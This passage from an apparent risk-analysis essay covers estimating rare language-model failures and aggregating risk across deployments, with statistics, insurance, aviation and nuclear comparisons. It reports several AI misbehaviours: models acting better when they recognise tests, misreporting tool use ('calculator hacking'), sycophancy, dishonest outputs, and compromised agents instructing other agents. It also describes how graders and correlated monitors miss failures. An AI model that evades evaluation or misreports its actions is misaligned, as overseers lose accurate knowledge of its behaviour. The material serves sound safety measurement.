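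| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the true failure rate may be far below 0.1%, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound to about 1,600 failures in a million uses.

The same rule applies to years of operation. To confirm that a deployment has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, as in the earlier example, a provider would need about 30,000 failure-free years, or three years from each of the 10,000 deployments.

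The bound assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers reword 30 questions a hundred times each, and all the wordings of a question succeed or fail together, they have only 30 independent trials and the bound is 10%. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate, so it doesn't show whether failures come singly or all at once.

### Measuring how close each query came to failing

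Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of the harmful answer the query's "elicitation probability" in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Two queries may both produce no harmful answers in a test, even though one has an elicitation probability of one in 50 and the other one in a billion. Measuring these probabilities therefore gives a tester information about the risk even when the test produces no harmful answers.

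Write $p_i$ for the elicitation probability of query $i$. The paper defines three kinds of risk for $n$ queries:

$$\text{worst-query risk}=\max_i p_i$$

$$\text{behaviour frequency}=P(p_i>\tau)$$

$$\text{aggregate risk}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries that produce the behaviour with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once if the model answers each query once. These measures can differ greatly. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behaviour frequency at a 50% threshold is zero, but the aggregate risk is about 63%.

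All three depend heavily on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is a quantile like VaR. A test of 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of $Q(100)$ and a rough one of $Q(1{,}000)$, but it is too small to estimate $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ directly.

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It predicts that the highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. The paper assumes the Gumbel pattern, under which the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score is close to a straight line:

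$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)=a\psi+b,\qquad a<0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.)

Suppose the fitted line puts $Q(100)$ at 0.01%, or $10^{-4}$, and $Q(1{,}000)$ at 0.1%, or $10^{-3}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Because the line is straight, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25, 1.69 and 1.27.

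| Queries | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few points it is based on. If $Q(1{,}000)$ on the line had been 0.2% instead, the forecast for a million queries would be 15%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each, all meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers measured how likely other models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence, or with a key word from it. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets of up to 90,000 queries for worst-query risk and up to 500,000 for aggregate risk.

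For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the estimates of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

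The paper reports average errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into factors, they are:

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 330 |

The average error was a factor of 47, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of those misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But a developer who relies on one forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

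A second experiment is closer to the problem of many deployments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into a sales or health assistant, for example. Under each prompt, the same model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by a factor of 1.15 on average. Other forecasts estimated how many prompts would lead the model to prefer the bad option, based on tests in which none had. These were off by a factor of 11, compared with about 12,600 for the baseline. A model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has real tools.

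The experiments used models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The largest extrapolation was to 500,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that a popular model answers. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but they had no way to check.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repeatedly asking the same question takes tens of thousands of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this repeated sampling by looking up the probability of one fixed sentence, but that misses every other way of giving the same harmful information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to count all the harmful answers with less computation than repeated sampling.

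They first showed that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with published weights. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

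Their method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect answers from this unsafe copy, and correct for the fact that the copy gives harmful answers too readily. If the original model would produce answer $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the copy with probability $\sigma(x)$, the estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

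where $h$ is 1 if a grading model judges the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original gives harmful answers one time in 10,000 and the copy one time in five, with the same ratio for every harmful answer. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failure at all.

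Angell and colleagues report that this method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers to each request. At a rate of one in 10,000, only about one of those answers would be harmful, so this is a weak check on the rarest cases. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, which nobody could confirm by sampling.

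The researchers also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, so a test needs many wordings of each request.

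To forecast the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues take the share $F(\tau)$ of tested queries whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is then

$$1-F(\tau)^n.$$

They estimated $F$ from 30% of the reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. This was easier than Jones and colleagues' task, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and could include rewordings of the same requests. The formula's forecast is also zero for any level above the highest in the test. A developer could combine the two methods, using the unsafe copy to measure each query and the straight line to extrapolate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same combination with a different sampling method.

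Creating the unsafe copy requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors seldom have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the model's answers. It finds the prompts with the worst results, generates similar ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst 0.1% of prompts. The paper estimates how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the estimates can compare two models under the same conditions but can't predict the failure rate in real use.

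### Estimates from real conversations

The most detailed estimates based on real use come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed identifying details from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the replies that fell into each of 20 categories of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers graded the new model's real conversations in the same way. In total, they used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

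The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. They finalized these forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

| Category | Forecast | After release | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| False statements about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Made-up facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
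| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

"Calculator hacking" is when a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents it as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, which for a billion replies would mean predicting 17,000 cases instead of 352,000. Assuming no change from the previous model would have given a much closer estimate.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over several releases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about in advance.

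Even with a sample this large, OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI's limit is close to the $3/n$ bound for the 700,000 conversations used to check GPT-5.4, which is about one in 230,000. The limit is higher for a kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assume that their search notices a new type only after ten cases, so they could rule out only new types more common than about one in 35,000.

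The sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all traffic through the API, which other companies use to build their products. It therefore covers ChatGPT better than it covers all the deployments a provider would have to include in a total.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 of OpenAI employees' programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A type of failure that never appeared in the simulation could still occur in as many as one in 18,000 tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.0002%, a billion outputs would include 2,000 cases.

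An outside auditor can try the simulation on public conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### How the estimates go wrong

All these estimates assume that future requests will resemble past ones. To test this, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period and on older ones from the GPT-5.2 release period. The change in traffic alone made estimates wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5. For calculator hacking, most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system, which are easier to fix. But the release of GPT-5.4 didn't suddenly change what people could do with the model. If a provider adds a new tool, old conversations will contain no attempts to use it. Measuring the rate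 every week after release would show any drift from the forecast.

Users who adapt are harder to account for because they search for requests that work. If a query has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting the harmful answer, and rewording it may work much sooner. The simulated attackers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues never adjusted to a refusal. A provider can recognise adaptation when failures concentrate in accounts that send many versions of one request, or when a model's failure rate rises on new conversations but stays level on old ones. Testers can also let an attacking program learn from each refusal and report the results by number of attempts, as OpenAI did for Astra.

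Models may also behave better in tests than in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This is a strong reason to prefer simulated conversations to traditional tests. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that suppressing that model's internal signs of recognising a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, after testing GPT-6 Astra before release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised them as tests. When a model recognises tests this often, 3,000 clean tests limit only the estimate of how often it fails in tests, not in use.

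The last problem is the grader. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and that the grader catches 80% of harmful answers but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless answer in 1,000. In a million answers, it flags 8 real failures and about 1,000 harmless answers, so the measured rate is 100 times too high. If $r$ is the share of answers flagged, $s$ the share of harmful answers caught and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the corrected estimate is

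$$p=\frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

This recovers the true rate only if the provider knows $f$ almost exactly. If the provider thought $f was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 13.5 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If it thought $f$ was 0.11%, the corrected rate would be negative. The provider can fix this by having people read the flagged answers, since a thousand is a manageable number.

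Missed failures are harder to find. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release. If it missed half of the failures both times, the forecast could match the later measurement even though both were half the true rate. If one answer in 100,000 were harmful, such a grader would miss one in every 200,000 answers, and people would have to read about 600,000 unflagged answers to be 95% sure of finding even one. Mixing known failures into the grader's work and counting how many it catches takes less work, but the known failures may be easier to recognise than the ones it has been missing.

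## Allowing for failures that strike many deployments at once

Even a perfect estimate of how often one deployment fails doesn't show how many will fail together, and deployments of the same model may all fail at once. They run on the same weights, so a prompt that draws a harmful answer from one copy will probably work on the others. The provider usually updates them at the same time, checks their requests with the same safety filter and runs them in the same few data centres. Each deployment also has its own instructions, data and tools, which can cause failures that the others don't share. Adding more deployments averages out these individual failures but not the common ones.

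### Why common failures do not average out

Nagaraj and Lee prove this for expected shortfall. In a simplified form of their model, the harm from deployment $k$ over a year is

$$L_k=J+\xi_k.$$

Here $J$ is the harm from a common failure, which costs every deployment an amount $M$ with probability $p$ and otherwise costs nothing. The individual part $\xi_k$ is independent from one deployment to the next and has an average of $\mu$. The average harm across $K$ deployments is therefore

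$$\bar L_K=J+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\xi_k.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term settles at $\mu$, by the law of large numbers. The first term doesn't change, because $J$ is the same for every deployment. Adding a fixed amount to a loss raises its ES by the same amount, so the ES of the average harm approaches $\mathrm{ES}_\tau(J)+\mu$, where $\tau$ is the ES level. If $p$ is no larger than $1-\tau$, the worst cases include every common failure, and $J$ is zero in the rest of them. This gives

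$$\mathrm{ES}_\tau(\bar L_K)\;\to\;\frac{M\,p}{1-\tau}+\mu.$$

Suppose that $M=100$, $p=0.1\%$ and $\tau=99\%$, and that there is no individual part. The limit is $100\times 0.1\%/1\%=10$ per deployment, while the expected harm is only 0.1. Adding deployments cannot bring the ES per deployment below 10, and each new deployment adds 10 to the ES of the total. If $p$ were 2%, common failures would make up all of the worst 1% of outcomes, and the limit would be 100.

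Now suppose that each deployment also has a 1% chance of failing by itself, again causing a harm of 100. The table shows the 99% ES of the average harm.

| Deployments | Individual failures only | With common failures as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.1 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 14.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Common failures raise the expected harm only from 1 to 1.1, but in a large fleet they account for most of the ES.

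Banks know a similar result from loan portfolios, where a recession can hurt every borrower at once. The theorem doesn't show that AI deployments have common failures, or how likely or large such failures are. Nagaraj and Lee call their parameters illustrative and describe calibration as the central open problem, since a provider may have seen only one fleet-wide failure, or none.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

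In one well-documented case, a failure shared by many deployments passed the provider's tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt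 the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode gives no figure for $M$, because OpenAI did not estimate how much harm the update did, and a single event provides little information about $p$. It also shows an advantage of sharing a model, since one reversal fixed the fault for everyone. If customers had each maintained their own fine-tune, each fine-tune might have needed a separate repair.

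### How insurers treat correlated AI losses

Insurers depend on individual losses averaging out, so it matters to them how many AI failures might happen together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Reinsurance News, says that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which might pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims where there would otherwise have been one bad product.

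In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard American liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. It is still unclear how many insurers will use the exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

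Chubb's approach comes closest to the division in the theorem. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at once. Chubb would therefore insure much of the individual part of the risk and leave the common part with its clients.

Other insurers sell cover designed for AI, but CSIS puts the highest limits at $25–50 million per customer. Such a limit is another rule applied to one unit at a time, in this case a customer. If 1,000 customers with $25 million of cover each claimed in full because of a single fault, the insurers would owe $25 billion. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario with around $100 billion of direct losses, which comes from the AI insurance specialist AIUC and is not a forecast.

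These exclusions are weak evidence of how strongly AI failures depend on one another, because an insurer with little loss history might exclude AI even if failures were independent. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or how those customers control them. Not everyone in the industry supports broad exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty".

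### Spreading deployments over different models

The most obvious way to lower the floor is to use more than one model. Suppose the provider divides its deployments evenly among several models, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 100 in every deployment running on it.

| Models | Chance that any model fails | Average harm if one fails | 99% ES | 99.9% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
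| 1 | 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 5 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

The worst likely outcome improves immediately, but the 99% ES doesn't fall until there are more than ten models. The provider needs ES at more than one level to see the difference, as in the earlier comparison between 10 groups of deployments and a single group.

The table assumes that the models fail independently. If half of each model's 0.1% chance of failure came from causes that make every model fail at once, the 99.9% ES would be 75 with two models and about 53 with 20. It could never fall below 50, however many models the provider used.

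Failures in different deployments are likely to share causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data, adapt or distil the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

#### Evidence from pairs of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did highly accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors may therefore become more correlated as models improve.

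Choosing a second model from another family does little to reduce shared errors. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and another 5%, both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, as if one model were checking another's work. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly higher for different families. Differences in accuracy between pairs affected the share more than whether the models came from the same family.

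#### Evidence from whole groups

Pairwise figures don't determine how often an entire group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on 100 of 1,000 questions, and every pair shares 30 failures. All three might fail on the same 30 questions, or each pair might share a different 30 and all three might never fail together. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured joint failure directly by giving mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted joint failure on only 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model,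 so some of the 17 may not be real failures.

Correlation also reduces the value of using several models as monitors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies a formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ judges with an average correlation $\rho$ are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items.

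In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell to 24% when one model wrote all five. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a program had to handle, which suggests that diversity may help less in unusual conditions. The researchers note that Knight and Leveson had earlier found shared failures among human programming teams, so the problem is not unique to AI.

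#### How far these results apply to deployments

The strength of the dependence varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although the remaining models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, partly because models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. A provider therefore needs to measure the dependence for the kind of failure it is worried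 about.

All these studies measure whether models fail on the same questions, which can happen just because some questions are hard. For many deployments to fail at once, a trigger must also reach them within a short time. If the trigger is one company's faulty update, models from other companies give good protection, however similar their answers are. They give much less protection against a published attack that exploits a weakness they all learned from the same data, and none if every model runs behind the same faulty filter.

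The second model may also fail more often by itself than the first. Moving half the deployments to it would then raise the individual part $\mu$, and the provider has to weigh that increase against the lower floor.

### Staged updates and separation

A provider that wants to keep one model can update its deployments in stages. Suppose the 0.1% chance of a common failure comes entirely from faulty updates. The provider installs each update on 1% of deployments, waits, and has a 90% chance of noticing a fault before continuing. A fault then reaches everyone with a probability of 0.01% and stops at the first stage with a probability of 0.09%. In the second case, the average harm across all deployments is 1 instead of 100. The 99% ES becomes

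$$\frac{0.01\%\times 100+0.09\%\times 1}{1\%}=1.09,$$

compared with 10 before.

Almost all of this reduction depends on noticing the fault. OpenAI tried the sycophantic update on a small group first, but it mainly measured whether those users liked the answers, which they seemed to. If the provider never notices faults at the first stage, the ES goes back to 10. Staging also doesn't protect against a weakness that is in the weights from the start but that nobody discovers until a year after release.

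Failures can spread between deployments, for example through shared passwords or software tools, and separating the deployments limits how far they spread. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, each compromised AI agent would on average compromise two more, and a large outbreak would reach about 80% of the fleet. Dividing the fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of the fleet. An attacker who could start in all four groups would still reach about 80%.

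If agents exchange messages, the provider has to limit which agents can send instructions to which, as well as isolate their passwords. Otherwise, a compromised agent could instruct another to take a harmful action, which the second would carry out with its own legitimate permissions. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents running on entirely different models can still fail together if they imitate one another more under stress. Nobody has yet tested whether they do. In one experiment their paper describes, language models without special instructions copied others less often than human professionals had.

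### Reporting a range when the dependence is unknown

Few providers will know how many of their failures have a common cause. They can still calculate the total twice, once as if all deployments failed independently and once as if they all failed together, and report both figures. Suppose a provider has 400 deployments, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of a severe failure that costs €1 million. The expected cost is €2 million a year in every row below.

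| Share of each deployment's failure risk that is common to all | 99% ES of the total (€ million) |
|---|---|
| None (independent) | 6.6 |
| 1% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 26 |
| All (fully joint) | 200 |

The figure for fully joint failures is the upper bound described earlier, which is the sum of the deployments' ES. The figure for independent failures isn't a strict lower bound, but copies of one model are unlikely to have a lower total risk than that.

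Because the range is so wide, the provider should work out how much dependence between deployments its limit allows. If the limit on the total ES were €50 million, the provider would meet it as long as no more than about 22% of the failure risk was common to all deployments. It could then look for evidence of whether the common share is that low, for example by classifying past incidents by whether their cause could have affected other deployments.

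Even the fully joint figure can be too low. If the provider estimated the 0.5% from years without a common failure, the estimate may leave out such failures altogether. Having many deployments doesn't help, because a year of running 400 of them is only one trial of whether a common failure occurs. After ten years without one, the provider can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 26%.

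The provider therefore has to assume a chance of a common failure and show how much the total depends on it. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend assuming values and running a sensitivity analysis instead of giving a single estimate. In this example, each of the 400 deployments keeps its independent 0.5% risk, and the provider adds a separate chance that all of them fail at once.

| Assumed yearly chance that all 400 fail together | 99% ES of the total (€ million) |
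|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 |
| 0.01% | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 46 |
| 1% | about 400 |

An auditor can't tell these rows apart from ten clean years of data, so they should ask why the provider chose the chance it assumed, and whether the total would still be within the limit if that chance were ten times higher.

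## Setting a total limit and dividing it among deployments

A provider that adds up the risk of every deployment still needs a basis for accepting or rejecting the total. It can first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then use that limit to set how much each deployment may contribute. Aircraft certification has done something similar since the 1960s. Nuclear regulators have mostly set limits for one reactor at a time, and have had to consider what those limits mean for a site with several reactors.

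### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

In aviation, a failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft that one or more failures bring about, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. American guidance allows each catastrophic failure condition an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which contains this guidance, traces the figure to the British certification of Concorde:

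1. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. It estimated roughly that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them, so all system failures together could have a probability of one in 10 million per hour.
3. Proving that a design met this total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share.

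$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 10\%}{100}=10^{-9}$$

The division is valid no matter how the conditions depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of them occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. But the limit for each condition is based on an assumed total of a hundred conditions, so an aircraft with 300, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The guidance also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as close enough, which could triple the total again.

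The FAA combines its numerical limit with rules that apply however low the calculated probability is. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and a manufacturer cannot rely on a calculation if experience suggests that the condition can occur. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because the safety record has been acceptable with both the limit and these rules in force. That record is therefore not evidence that dividing a total would be enough by itself.

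The limit is also a rate per flight hour, so the expected number of accidents grows with the amount of flying. If all the aircraft of one type flew 100 million hours over their lifetimes, a condition at the limit would have about a 10% chance of occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause ten accidents on average. Aviation rules divide the limit among the conditions within an aircraft but do not lower it when airlines buy more aircraft. An AI provider that wants to cap the yearly total also has to account for the number of deployments.

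### Sites with several reactors

Nuclear regulators often limit the frequency of core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel in a reactor. A common benchmark is one core-damage accident per reactor in 100,000 years, according to a survey of more than 20 national organisations summarised in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026). The benchmark applies to each reactor largely because analysts have traditionally assessed reactors separately. A site with six reactors may therefore have six times the risk of a site with one, even though every reactor meets the same benchmark.

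In *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, Fleming (2011) argues that American goals for the risk of death should apply to the combined risk from all the reactors on a site, because people who live nearby are exposed to all of them. An advisory committee to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reached the same view, but couldn't agree on what to do about the core-damage goal. Fleming adds that summing separate assessments of each reactor is not enough, because most of them leave out accidents that damage two reactors at once.

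He reports figures from a 1983 study of Seabrook in New Hampshire, which was planned with two largely independent reactors, though only one was built. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, give newer figures for an existing site with two nearly identical reactors. The last two rows for that site follow from the first two.

| Core-damage accidents per 100,000 years | Seabrook, as planned | NRC's two-reactor site |
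|---|---|---|
| At one particular reactor | 23 | 12.5 |
| At both reactors together | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| At one or both | 43 | 23.7 |
| Sum of the two separate figures | 46 | 25 |

The sum slightly overstates how often accidents happen because it counts an accident at both reactors twice, and it doesn't show that such an accident is twice as large. If the reactors on the newer site failed independently, both would suffer core damage in the same year about 1.6 times in 100 million years. Cooper and Kuritzky's estimate is more than 800 times higher, and earthquakes account for just over half of it. They had little data on shared failures and chose cautious assumptions, so the true figure may be lower, but probably not by enough to make independence a good approximation.

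Regulators have responded in different ways, particularly since the 2011 accident at Fukushima, where three reactors melted down:

- Britain sets its targets for the risk of death, and for accidents that kill 100 people, for the whole site. South Korea calculates its fatality risks for each reactor, according to Gordon and colleagues.
- In the United States, Hudson and Modarres (2017) found that official policy excluded simultaneous accidents from comparisons with the safety goals, although nearly 60% of sites had more than one reactor.
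- Canada's regulator, the CNSC (2014), required a risk assessment of the whole Pickering site, or at least a method for making one, before it would lift a hold on running reactors past the assumed design life of their pressure tubes.
- A new optional American licensing route, which the NRC's commissioners approved in March 2026, defines a plant as one or more reactors, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk measures, and that their assessments should cover effects involving several reactor modules.

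In 2005 the NRC's staff considered a simpler solution for plants with several small reactors, dividing the existing core-damage goal among them. Fleming notes that this would ignore how much less harm a small core can do. An equal division makes sense only if the units could do similar amounts of damage.

### Dividing a limit among 10,000 deployments

Suppose an AI provider decides to tolerate an average of 0.01 severe failures a year, or one in a century, across everything it runs. With 10,000 similar deployments, each may have a failure rate of

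$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000}=10^{-6}$$

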